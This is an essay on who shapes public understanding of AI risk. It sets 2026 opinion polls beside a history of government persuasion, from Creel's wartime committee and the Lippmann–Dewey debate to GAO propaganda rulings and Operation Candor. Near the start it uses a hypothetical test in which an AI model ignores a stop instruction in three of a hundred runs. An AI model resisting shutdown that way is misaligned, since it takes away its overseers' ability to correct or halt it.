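# Who should shape public understanding of AI risk, and how

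## Who speaks to the public about AI risk, and what the public thinks

AI risk is the possibility of harm from artificial intelligence systems. The term covers harms that already happen, such as fraud with cloned voices and jobs lost to automation, and harms that have not happened, including a catastrophe that kills a large part of humanity. The most extreme category is existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control over its future.

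Experts disagree about the size of the risk, mainly because the worst of it would come from machines more capable than people, which nobody can yet observe. With no record of failures to count, forecasters have to judge how fast AI will improve, whether present training methods will produce systems that keep to their makers' intentions, and whether anyone would notice in time if they did not. Small differences on each of these questions can leave two well-informed people far apart on the overall risk.

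### One fact, four wordings

Suppose a developer tests a new AI model a hundred times, and in three of the runs the model ignores an instruction to stop.

Informing people means giving them facts and reasons so that they can reach their own conclusions. A newspaper does this when it prints the result and explains the instruction and the test. Persuasion aims to bring people to a particular belief or action. A safety group tries to persuade readers when it writes that three failures in a hundred are too many for software that will run hospitals, and asks them to back a law on outside testing. Persuasion can be honest, as it is here, or dishonest.

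Then someone posts, "It already refuses to be switched off. Is it in your child's bedroom tonight?" The post relies on fear and works best on readers who do not stop to ask what the test was. It is an example of manipulation, which is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning. Meanwhile, an industry association hires fifty video makers to tell their followers, as if it were their own opinion, that the model obeys 97% of the time and there is nothing to worry about. This is propaganda, meaning organised persuasion that serves its sponsor's aims and is often one-sided or hides its source.

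The 97% figure is accurate, so propaganda can consist of true statements. It does not have to be alarming either. Scholars disagree about exactly what counts as propaganda, and some would include the safety group's campaign. Each version also has a frame, which is the aspect of the issue it emphasizes. One version emphasizes hospitals, another children, and a third reliability.

### The speakers

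Governments can learn things from their intelligence services and regulators that the public doesn't hear. They also have elections to win and industries to protect. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax" (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*) and has resisted a slowdown for fear that China would gain an advantage (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

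Developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, know the most because they see unreleased systems and failed tests months before anyone else does. But they also sell the product. A reassuring message protects sales and keeps rules light, but an alarming one can also benefit them, since it makes the product sound powerful and may help them shape the rules for everyone. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) recounts that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, argued publicly for slowing AI development, after current and former Anthropic employees had warned that AI could kill everyone.

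Those employees know one company from the inside, but they may play down the risks if they hold its shares, or exaggerate them if they quit in anger. Academic researchers know the methods and the published evidence but seldom know the newest models, and public attention can bring them grants and status.

Campaign groups rely mostly on what others have published, and stand to gain members, donations and the laws they want. They span the political left and right. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser on the far right, headlined the same "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington in September, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

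Paid promoters, such as advertising firms and video makers who post a message for a fee, need to know only their instructions. They usually serve their client's interests. Large sums are available for political persuasion about AI. The Star reported in *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Greg Brockman, president of the developer OpenAI, put tens of millions of dollars into electing AI-friendly candidates in the 2026 midterms and lobbying for light regulation. Journalists know what their sources tell them and what they have time to check, and they need an audience. Much of what the public hears from everyone else comes through them.

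### What Americans think of AI

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 US adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The poll ran from 24 to 28 September and had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Sixty-four percent of respondents, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, said AI technology in the US was developing too quickly. About a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow.

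That result looks solid, because a different pollster had found nearly the same thing in February, even though it also let people answer "not sure". Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% said too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, and 16% "not sure".

On whether AI is good or bad overall, the wording matters a great deal more. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys from 2026, using only those with random samples. (Polls that anyone can sign up for may go badly wrong. One of them found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth; Pew put the same question to a random sample and found 3%.)

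Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June how the "increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel, and found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally both. Gallup and Bentley University surveyed 3,270 adults in May and also found 9% on the positive side, while nearly four in ten said AI does more harm than good, according to Semafor. The positive share was much larger in polls that offered no middle option. In Quinnipiac University's March poll of 1,397 adults, 55% expected more harm and 34% more good. In an October Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults for ABC News and the Washington Post, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. A fifth survey, of 1,320 adults by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, also found more negative than positive views.

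Either 9% or 42% of the country is enthusiastic about AI, depending on whether people may answer "both". Negative answers outnumber positive ones in all five wordings, but not in every poll question, contrary to Roser's title. In the same Ipsos poll, respondents split 50% to 49% on whether AI was good or bad for them personally, as The Pulse of NH reported. Polling for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, found that 42% of voters expected AI to be more helpful in future and 39% expected it to be more harmful.

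Public unease about AI has risen unevenly. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since. But Gallup found that the share who see AI doing more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40% in 2026.

### Do people fear extinction?

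In September, Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, which add up to the 73% cited in headlines. The poll surveyed 1,202 adults and had a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

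Other pollsters asked about much the same fear in different words during 2026. YouGov asked about technology in general, Public First polled for Politico, and Ipsos included extinction in its October list of risks. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of registered voters for the magazine *The Argument*.

| Poll | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
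| Quinnipiac University Poll, September, 1,202 adults | Whether future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Public First, September, 2,064 adults, in Blaze Media | The risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% at least a moderate risk; 17% almost certain |
| YouGov, March | Whether "a technology" will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| Ipsos, October, 2,545 adults, in The Pulse of NH | The risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high risk |
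| *The Argument*, May–June, 3,008 registered voters, in Jain | Whether humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |

"Could potentially" in the Quinnipiac question covers even a remote possibility, and a person who is somewhat concerned about a remote possibility may still think it will never happen. Fewer people express the stronger beliefs that the other questions ask about. Some of the gap may reflect a real change of mind, since the YouGov survey came months before the September warnings. Still, a campaigner who says that three-quarters of Americans are worried about human survival and an opponent who replies that barely a quarter of voters expect extinction would both be telling the truth.

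More people worry about other dangers than about extinction. In the Ipsos poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI breaking into secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing, about twice the share for extinction. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents, meaning systems that act on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September survey of 2,051 adults in which most people wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it completely, partly because they think the US has to compete with China.

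All of this is American opinion, and other regions differ. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on surveys by Ipsos, Pew and others across more than 30 countries, finds that Southeast Asian countries are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it. North Americans and Europeans expect less from AI and are more sceptical of it. A message that suits a nervous American public may therefore make little sense to people in Southeast Asia.

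### Concern is not salience

The salience of an issue is how important people consider it compared with other issues, and it can change separately from their opinion about it. Butler's *Americans most concerned about inflation and cost of living* reports that the share of Americans who named the war with Iran as their top concern fell from 24% to 10% between April and July 2026, in polling by Marquette University Law School. Their view of the war did not improve over that period, but they had become more worried about something else.

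In the poll that Jain describes, 27% of voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, so roughly nine in ten of those who expected extinction ranked two other issues above it.

Voters get a grocery bill every week and can punish somebody for it, but on AI they have no obvious person to vote for. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he feared for his job and brought up the *Terminator* films, then added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Someone who feels this powerless can be sincerely frightened of AI and still vote on petrol prices. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that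 runs a podcast, that AI is not a front-of-mind topic for the general public, so survey questions about it need special care.

Chapman University's annual survey of American fears is often cited as evidence that AI moved up the list during 2026, but it does not show this. The survey ranked AI harming politics third and AI hurting the economy seventh, and Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) described AI as "climbing the ranks". But Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* explains that 2026 was the first year the survey included questions specifically about AI, so there are no earlier rankings to compare with. The survey is also another measure of concern, since it records how afraid people are of each thing.

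The election campaign is better evidence of how much AI matters to voters. iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra* reports that, less than two weeks before the November vote, AI and data centres, the large computer facilities that AI runs on, had become major topics in close races in Ohio and Michigan, and some Republican candidates were distancing themselves from the Trump administration's support for the building boom. AI probably did become more important to voters, though much of the increase seems to be about data centres, which people oppose mainly over electricity costs, water and noise. But the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities in a late-October Gallup poll, according to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026).

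Because the public is worried about AI but not paying close attention, whoever reaches it can have a lot of influence. Most people cannot test an unreleased AI model, and few could judge whether a developer's safety report is any good, so they have to go by who is talking. Researchers call this influence of the speaker's identity on whether people believe a message the messenger effect. The speakers with the best access to the models are widely distrusted. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and in a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% thought the companies were promoting AI to give themselves more power. This raises the questions of who should tell the public about the dangers of AI and how forcefully they may try to persuade people.

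## The argument over governments persuading their own citizens, from 1917

Americans have argued since the First World War about whether a democratic government may try to change its own citizens' minds. The United States stayed out of the war for two and a half years, then declared war on Germany on 6 April 1917, when many Americans still thought the fighting was none of their business. Eight days later President Woodrow Wilson created the Committee on Public Information and put the journalist George Creel in charge.

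### Creel's committee

Creel used every medium he could find. In its final report, the Committee on Public Information (1920) listed about 6,000 press releases, 75 million pamphlets handed out in the United States, 1,438 drawings for posters and similar uses, a daily official newspaper, feature films, and a war exhibition that two million people attended in Chicago in two weeks. The committee also supervised the newspapers' voluntary censorship. It got American film companies to agree to export only orders that included some war films, so cinemas in neutral countries that wanted Charlie Chaplin's films had to take war films too. The committee's work cost the government about $4.5 million.

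Its best-known invention was the Four Minute Men, volunteers who gave short speeches in cinemas during the intermission. The committee in Washington picked the topic and dates and sent out a bulletin with points to stress, lines of argument and a sample speech. Local chairmen, who each needed written endorsements from three prominent citizens, recruited the speakers. The speakers wrote their own talks but had to follow the bulletin's policy and stay within four minutes. Audiences therefore heard Washington's message from somebody from their own town, an early and deliberate use of the messenger effect. A slide on the screen told them that the speaker had the committee's authority.

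The speeches covered topics from war bonds and saving food to "Unmasking German Propaganda". The scheme spread to churches, lodges, lumber camps and Indian reservations. Schoolchildren competed to become Junior Four Minute Men, and bulletins went to about 200,000 schools. By the committee's count, 75,000 speakers gave 755,190 speeches to 314 million listeners. The country had about 110 million people, so the committee counted many of them several times, and about a third of the speech and listener totals is guesswork. History Matters, a history teaching site, gives 7.5 million speeches, ten times the official number. The government spent $101,555 on the scheme, or 13 cents a speech. Volunteers and local donors bore most of the real cost, at least $2.5 million by the committee's own estimate.

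Creel said none of it was propaganda, a word he thought the Germans had ruined. In his report, he called the work "educational and informative only", but six pages later he described getting "American propaganda film" into foreign cinemas.

After the war, the committee's reputation fell quickly. Headquarters had told speakers in 1917 not to arouse hatred, but a 1918 speech called the Germans "baby killing educated gorillas", according to National History Day's *Four Minute Men*, a student project that cites the organisation's own newsletter. The committee also got some facts wrong. Creel (1920), in *How We Advertised America*, spent whole chapters answering charges that he had censored the press, faked a naval success for the Fourth of July and lied about aircraft. In the aircraft affair, the committee had released photographs with captions that greatly overstated how many American warplanes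 were on their way to France. It also emerged that Allied governments had told worse lies, such as the British story of German "corpse factories", which The Bulwark's *Public Opinion at 100* mentions.

The government also backed its persuasion with force. In June 1917 Wilson said "woe be to the man" who tried to stand in the way, according to 1914-1918-online, a scholarly encyclopedia of the war. That month Congress passed the Espionage Act, which courts later used to jail opponents of the war, including Eugene Debs, who had run for president as a Socialist. Anyone who stood up in a cinema to disagree with a Four Minute Man took a real risk.

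### Lippmann: people act on pictures

It is hard to tell whether the committee changed minds, but people at the time believed it had, and this worried them. One of them was Walter Lippmann, a journalist who had written propaganda leaflets for the US Army in France. In *Public Opinion* (1922), he judged that the government had "very largely succeeded" in creating a single public opinion across America, and set out to explain how this could be done.

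The book opens on a remote island in 1914. English, French and German residents lived there as friends for six weeks after their countries had gone to war, because the mail steamer had not yet brought the news. They behaved sensibly given how they pictured the world. Lippmann thought everybody is in this position nearly all the time. The real environment is too big and complicated, and changes too quickly, for anyone to know directly, so people act on a simplified picture of it, which he called a pseudo-environment, though their actions have effects in the real one.

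Whoever supplies the public's picture of an event can therefore influence how people act, but Lippmann argued that propaganda needs a barrier that keeps the public from seeing the event for themselves. In February 1916 the Germans announced that they had taken Fort Douaumont, near Verdun. French headquarters did not know how, so the staff invented a bitter battle with heavy German losses and French troops fighting their way back past the fort. In fact a few German soldiers had found the door open and captured the handful of men inside. French military writers believed the invented battle and began to ask why the Germans in the fort had not surrendered, so headquarters had to ask the press to drop the subject.

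Ordinary confidentiality or the public's lack of time can create a barrier between the public and events, even without a censor. Every official decides what to mention and what to leave out, and Lippmann concluded that every leader is to some degree a propagandist. The secrecy around an unreleased AI model is this kind of barrier.

Lippmann thought democratic theory had no answer to this because its founders had assumed that citizens would pick up the knowledge they needed, which was plausible in a village. Newspapers could not fill the gap, since nobody can supply every reader with a competent opinion about everything for a few cents a day. He proposed instead that independent experts should explain the unseen facts to decision-makers. He used the phrase "the manufacture of consent" to describe what leaders were already doing and getting better at, though readers often remember him as advocating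 it.

Lippmann (1925), in *The Phantom Public*, was more pessimistic. He followed public affairs for a living and still could not form a worthwhile opinion on every question, and he had never met a president or a professor who could. He thought better schooling would not help much, because problems change faster than teachers can teach them. The important difference, in his view, was between insiders, who are in a position to understand a problem and act on it, and outsiders, who are not. He did not think insiders were better people, and an insider on one subject is an outsider on others, so an excellent car manufacturer can talk nonsense about politics.

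Lippmann thought outsiders could still step in when the insiders failed, using crude tests that need no expertise. He wanted them to insist on open debate, because rival advocates tend to expose one another even when the audience cannot follow the arguments. He also told them to notice which side is least willing to submit its whole claim to an outside inquiry. Someone who cannot judge an AI company's safety report can apply this test by finding out whether the company lets independent testers in. Lippmann admitted that the test does not help if everyone accepts an inquiry, and that a sincere person may still be wrong.

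He was content to trust a statesman who said openly that he could not disclose all the facts, but saw harm in "the pretense that all is being told".

### Dewey's reply

John Dewey, the best-known American philosopher of the time, agreed that the public was scattered and confused, that industrial society had consequences no ordinary citizen could trace, and that specialists had to do the investigating. But in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he argued that the main problem was a lack of community, more than a lack of information. People affected by the same decisions no longer recognised one another as a public with shared interests, so they could not act together.

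Dewey objected to leaving matters to experts because he thought it would make them worse experts. A shoemaker knows how to mend a shoe, but only the person wearing it knows that it pinches and where. Experts who stop hearing from the public become a class with interests of its own and lose the knowledge of what people need. Dewey argued that citizens must be able to judge what research means for their common life, even if they can't do the research themselves. They could learn to do this through better public discussion and through local communities in which people talk to each other. He was vague about how to achieve this, and his critics have complained about it ever since.

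Lippmann and Dewey agreed more than their reputations suggest. Lippmann conceded that experts are not always expert, that supposedly impartial tribunals may be partial, and that a new rule is unlikely to work unless the people who must live under it understand and approve of it to some degree. Dewey conceded that most citizens cannot investigate for themselves. They disagreed about when the public should be involved. Lippmann thought it should step in late, to choose between insiders when things have gone wrong, while Dewey wanted it to help decide from the start what counts as a problem.

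Dewey's argument that the person wearing a shoe knows best where it pinches applies well to the AI harms that people already feel. A translator who has lost half her work knows something about automation that laboratory researchers do not. The argument is much weaker for extinction, because by the time anyone could report the harm, it would be too late. The public has to act on someone's description of that danger, which makes it hard to avoid Lippmann's question of who provides the description.

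### Lasswell and Bernays

The political scientist Harold Lasswell studied the war's propaganda in *Propaganda Technique in the World War* (1927) and did not condemn propaganda in itself. He defined it as the management of collective attitudes through significant symbols, such as flags, slogans or stories of atrocities. In 1928 he wrote that, as a tool, it was no more moral or immoral than a pump handle. On this view, an army recruiter and a campaigner against tuberculosis use the same technique, and people should judge them by their aims and results.

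This is useful because it stops each side from reserving the word for the other side's efforts. But it leaves out whether a campaigner chooses to hide who is paying, and people may reasonably object to the hiding even when they share the campaigner's aim.

Edward Bernays went further and defended professional persuasion. He had worked for Creel's committee and made his living in public relations, a field he helped found. He knew Lippmann's work well and quoted it in his 1923 book, and the notes in the Museum of Public Relations' *The 100th Anniversary Edition* explain the quotations. In *Propaganda* (1928), Bernays argued that modern life presents too many choices for anyone to examine, so people need specialists, whom he called an "invisible government," to narrow them down. In his 1947 essay "The Engineering of Consent," he argued that freedom of speech includes the freedom to persuade,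 and that democratic leaders should master the techniques of persuasion because demagogues certainly will.

Bernays built a business on Lippmann's diagnosis. Lippmann had wanted independent people to check the pictures in the public's heads, while Bernays offered to shape those pictures for clients. He relied on competition among persuaders as the safeguard. That is reasonable when two soap companies are arguing, but it fails when one persuader can vastly outspend the rest or conceal who he is, and a government can easily do both.

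### What American law forbids

After the Second World War, Congress wanted to answer Soviet propaganda abroad without creating another Creel committee at home. The Smith-Mundt Act of 1948 authorised the State Department to tell foreigners about the United States through broadcasts, publications and exchanges. Congress tightened the limits on domestic use in 1972 and 1985, so for decades Americans could not easily obtain the material their government produced for audiences abroad.

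Congress changed this in 2012 with an amendment that lets the State Department and the government's international broadcasters release their material inside the country on request. They still may not spend their funds to influence American opinion, so critics are mostly wrong when they say, as they often do, that the amendment legalised domestic propaganda. The bigger weakness of Smith-Mundt is that it does not cover other departments, such as defence or health.

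The main rule for the government as a whole is a sentence in the annual spending laws. Protect Democracy's *There Are No Federal Funds for Propaganda* (2026) explains that since 1951 Congress has barred agencies from spending money on "publicity or propaganda" inside the United States without its permission. Congress did not define those words, so the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has had to do so. Because agencies must be free to explain what they do, GAO reads the ban narrowly and applies it to three kinds of communication.

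| Category | What GAO looks for | A case that broke the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Purely partisan | No connection with the agency's duties, or a design to help a party or candidate | The Education Department paid for an analysis of whether media coverage showed the Bush administration and the Republicans as committed to education (2005) |
| Self-aggrandising | Puffery that glorifies an agency or official | A presidential advisory committee, whose only legal job was to advise the president, hired a publicity expert (1986) |
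| Covert | Concealment of the government's role from the audience | The White House drug policy office made ready-to-air news stories that local television stations ran as independent journalism (2005) |

GAO's tests don't require an agency's message to be true or balanced, so an agency may campaign hard for its own policy as long as it identifies itself as the source. In 2010, GAO cleared a health department website that promoted the president's health reform while Congress was still considering the bill.

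The partisan category is especially narrow. GAO (2019) allowed a tweet from the Environmental Protection Agency that named a party and said its senators had been unable to block an appointment, because the tweet had some connection with the agency's business. During the government shutdown of October 2025, the website of the Centers for Disease Control carried a banner blaming a "Democrat-led government shutdown". The campaign group Common Cause (2025) complained that the banner was illegal partisan propaganda. It may well have been partisan, but a notice about whether an agency is open is plainly connected with official business, so GAO's earlier rulings may not help the complaint much.

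### The clean water case

GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency--Application of Publicity or Propaganda and Anti-Lobbying Provisions* (2015) shows the ban at work. In 2014 the EPA proposed a disputed rule about which streams and wetlands federal law protects. It promoted the rule on Thunderclap, a service that posted one message on many people's social media accounts at the same time. The EPA wrote the message, which began, "Clean water is important to me. I support EPA's efforts to protect it". It went out on 29 September 2014 on 980 accounts, which had about 1.8 million friends and followers in total.

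GAO considered the message's audience to be the 1.8 million, not the 980 supporters who passed it on. The supporters knew that the EPA had written it, since they had signed up on a page with the agency's name at the top, but the audience saw a friend who seemed to be speaking for himself. GAO had ruled the same way when the Medicare agency sent television stations finished news videos and when the Small Business Administration sent newspapers prewritten editorials, because the viewers and readers did not know the source, even though the editors did.

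The EPA replied that it had hidden nothing, because the message named the agency and linked to its website. GAO answered that naming the EPA did not identify it as the author, and that "I support EPA's efforts" made it look as if somebody else was writing. GAO accepted that the supporters may have sincerely agreed with every word, but this did not matter because the point of the ban is to make the government identify itself.

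In a parallel campaign called #DitchtheMyth, people could tweet the EPA's rebuttals of what it considered false claims about the rule. GAO cleared it. The ready-made tweets ended with "@EPAWater", and the graphics carried the agency's logo. So the government may lawfully do counter-messaging, and may even write the words for citizens to post, if the words come with a label. In this case the label was nine characters long. (GAO also found that the EPA had broken a separate ban on lobbying, by linking from its blog to pages where a surfers' group and an environmental group urged readers to write to Congress.)

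The decision had little practical effect. Bogardus (2015), in *EPA comes out swinging against 'covert propaganda' charge*, reported that an EPA official attacked it in a blog post within days. Nine months later, in its formal reply, EPA (2016), the agency still referred to "alleged violations". Officials who knowingly spend money that Congress has forbidden them to spend can face up to two years in prison, as Protect Democracy notes, but almost no one is prosecuted.

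The rule also has a large gap. The Defense Department gave talking points, meetings and travel to retired officers who worked as media analysts, hoping they would defend its war policies. GAO found no violation, because the department had not engaged them to deliver a particular message. A government can therefore get favorable commentary without disclosing its role if it finds people who already agree with it, briefs them well, and lets them choose their own words.

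### Cognitive infiltration

Two law professors, Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule, proposed going well beyond this in "Conspiracy Theories: Causes and Cures" (2009). They wrote about people who believe false and harmful theories, such as that the US government staged the attacks of 11 September 2001. They argued that many of these people are not irrational, but move in closed circles where they hear evidence on only one side. Official denials do not help, they argued, because they come from the people under suspicion.

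Sunstein and Vermeule suggested "cognitive infiltration", in which government agents or their allies would join conspiracy theorists' online groups and meetings, openly or anonymously, and raise doubts about the theories. They saw that anonymous agents could achieve more, but that the theories would gain strength if anyone caught the agents. They assumed throughout that the government meant well.

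Critics challenged that assumption. The journalist Glenn Greenwald argued in 2010 that the anonymous version looked like the covert domestic propaganda that American law already forbids, and pointed out that officials have lied about important things. The philosopher David Coady objected that governments do sometimes conspire, so a policy of undermining conspiracy theories will undermine some true ones. The FBI's secret infiltration of civil rights and anti-war groups, which ran until 1971, was a conspiracy that its victims would have been right to suspect. By 2010 Sunstein was working in the Obama White House, which made the idea look like a government plan, although nobody has shown that the administration adopted it.

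The professors were right that people ignore a speaker they distrust, however good his evidence is. But disguising the speaker works only until somebody finds out, and after that every honest doubter in the group looks like an agent. A truly independent speaker whom the group already trusts avoids this problem.

### Should democracies answer hostile propaganda with their own?

The economics blogger Noah Smith argued in *Liberalism is losing the information war*, a Noahpinion post written during the Biden presidency, that the United States had given up official persuasion just as Russia and China were spending heavily on it. In the 1940s the American government made films against fascism and bigotry. Smith complained that it now left the work to private citizens who argued with paid propagandists in their spare time, and he compared this to leaving national defence to people with homemade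 guns. He wanted the government to explain and defend liberal values again, using short videos or whatever else worked.

Smith's conditions were that the government should always say when it is the one speaking and should not censor Americans. He admitted that government censorship had silenced dissent the country needed during the Vietnam War, that the Bush administration had been less than honest in making its case for invading Iraq, and that any administration might use the machinery to make itself look good and turn people against the opposition. He also conceded that nobody knows how much foreign propaganda changes American opinion. That uncertainty weakens his case a good deal, since government abuse at home has a long record.

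In *The virtues of propaganda*, Hennessey defends the word "propaganda" itself. She argues that campaigners should not be afraid of propaganda, because feelings move people on subjects such as climate change and nuclear winter where academic papers do not. She may be right about feelings, but few people would object to a moving film about nuclear winter that was accurate and carried its maker's name.

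Distrust can end even a government effort that is conducted openly. In February 2022 the Department of Homeland Security chartered a Disinformation Governance Board to coordinate its work against false and misleading information. The department announced the board on 27 April, suspended it three weeks later after an outcry, and abolished it in August before it had ever met. In *Department of Homeland Security—Application of an Appropriations Act Prohibition* (2026), the Government Accountability Office concluded that creating the board had been illegal, though only because Congress had forbidden the department to reorganize its functions that year.

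A reader responded to Smith's essay by asking what version of the plan would still be a good idea if Donald Trump were president and Steve Bannon ran the government's media. Trump then won the 2024 election. When one administration builds an office to warn people about a danger such as AI, the next administration inherits the office with its budget and staff, and the new president may think the danger is a hoax. The clear labels Smith demands would help, because readers can discount a signed message from a government they distrust. But labels would not stop a president from filling every channel with signed messages, most of which would be legal under GAO's reading of the spending ban.

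## What earlier public campaigns about dangers achieved

Lippmann, Dewey and Bernays argued about persuasion with almost no data. Since 1945, scientists, officials and charities have run large campaigns about nuclear war, smoking, drugs and terrorism, and researchers have tried to find out whether some of them changed people's minds or behaviour.

### The atomic scientists

Some of the people who built the atomic bomb were the first to campaign about it. In late 1945, veterans of the Manhattan Project began pressing for international control of atomic energy. They soon supported a plan, proposed in March 1946 by a committee led by Dean Acheson of the State Department and the public administrator David Lilienthal, for an international authority to control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. That month the scientists published *One World or None*, a book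 of essays by Albert Einstein, Niels Bohr, J. Robert Oppenheimer and others, which sold about 100,000 copies. In one essay the physicist Philip Morrison, who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, imagined the same bomb exploding over New York.

*Fallout* (Boyer, 1998) shows that the atomic scientists frightened people on purpose, because they expected mass fear to make the public demand the abolition of atomic weapons. The office manager of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago advised one speaker to "scare them a little, and incidentally give them some scientific background". The chemist Harold Urey began a magazine article by saying that he was writing to frighten readers and was frightened himself. A 1947 story in *Reader's Digest* put the dead and missing after an attack on New York at 389,101. An editor there asked Oppenheimer to help with a similar article, which he wanted to make as sensational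 as he could with facts "which are true or which could be true".

Several people objected at the time. Bohr wanted more emphasis on what countries could achieve by cooperating. The critic Lewis Mumford thought people would stop listening if the scientists kept shouting. Lilienthal, who was running the government's Atomic Energy Commission by 1947, called fear "an unreliable ally" and complained that Americans had heard almost nothing but horror stories for two years.

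The campaign failed. The Soviet Union would not accept the American version of the plan, and by 1947 many of the scientists were exhausted and had given up politics. After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, President Truman went ahead with the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, and most of the public supported him. Boyer argues that the scientists had helped bring this about. Someone who learns that the bomb is terrible may conclude that nobody should have it or, just as easily, that their own country should have the most. Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and had taken part in the campaign, wrote in 1951 that it had left Americans "half-educated", since they understood how destructive the weapon was but not why they needed to negotiate.

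Boyer's evidence is articles, letters and the regrets of people who were there. It cannot separate the fear that the scientists spread from the fear that Hiroshima, Stalin and the Korean War would have caused anyway. He accepts that Soviet policy and anti-communism mattered too. Fear clearly did not win international control, but it is much less clear that the scientists' campaign fed the arms race.

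Boyer also describes a later case in which fear helped. From 1954, hydrogen bomb tests spread radioactive strontium over farmland, and it turned up in milk and babies' teeth. Federal officials played down the danger, scientists and journalists publicised it, and activists demanded an end to the tests. Boyer thinks public alarm was crucial in producing the 1963 treaty that banned tests above ground. The campaign warned of a harm that parents could easily picture, and it made a narrow demand that the American and Soviet governments could accept without giving up any bombs.

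Officials who tried to calm the public also had a poor record. In September 1945 the Australian reporter Wilfred Burchett described people in Hiroshima who had survived the blast uninjured but were dying of a strange illness, which was radiation sickness. An American officer in Tokyo told him he had fallen for Japanese propaganda, and *The New York Times* printed the same denial under the byline of William Laurence, who was also the Manhattan Project's official reporter.

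### Operation Candor

By 1952 the US government was keeping the most important facts about nuclear weapons secret. In November it tested its first hydrogen device, which was about five hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb and left an underwater crater where a Pacific island had been. Officials planned to announce only that the tests had included "experiments contributing to thermonuclear weapons research".

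Oppenheimer was then chairing a State Department panel on disarmament, whose report reached President Eisenhower in February 1953. According to Hewlett and Holl's *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, the panel argued that within five or ten years the Soviet Union would have enough weapons to destroy American society beyond recovery, and that few people understood this, even inside the government. Its first recommendation was that officials tell Americans candidly how many weapons there were and how quickly the numbers were growing. The panel thought the real danger was complacency, and it did not expect hysteria.

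Eisenhower liked the idea but also favoured secrecy. His defence secretary, Charles Wilson, argued that the facts would frighten people. In May a committee of the National Security Council backed what officials now called Operation Candor, but it dropped the weapon counts and suggested instead describing how many square miles a bomb could devastate. Eisenhower then decided that official statements should refer only to "atomic" weapons and never to "thermonuclear" ones, so the campaign could not mention the hydrogen bomb, which had inspired it. Lewis Strauss, the president's adviser on atomic energy, considered Candor foolish at best and suspected Oppenheimer of being a security risk. Oppenheimer published an article comparing the two powers to "two scorpions in a bottle", but he complained that he had to explain the arms race "without revealing anything".

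Meanwhile the campaign's purpose was changing from giving citizens facts so that they could judge the government's policy, as the panel had wanted, to winning their support for it. The Eisenhower Foundation's *Operation Candor Plan to Educate Americans About the Soviet Threat* summarises the plan of July 1953, which called for six fifteen-minute programmes on radio and television and a national advertising campaign. The topics now included communism inside the United States, and the speakers included J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI. In the last programme Eisenhower would ask people to buy savings bonds, give blood and support civil defence. According to *Operation Candor*, a press report from that summer, the president believed Americans often opposed necessary programmes because they did not fully understand them.

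Nobody could write a satisfactory opening speech for Operation Candor. Eisenhower complained that the drafts described a Soviet attack and then an American counterattack, "bang-bang, no hope, no way out at the end". The Substack writer johnw, in *Drafting the Speech that Would Initiate Operation Candor*, asks whether the drafts or the situation were to blame. Probably both were. The situation was gloomy, but a speech is also bad if it tells millions of people they may die and gives them nothing to do about it.

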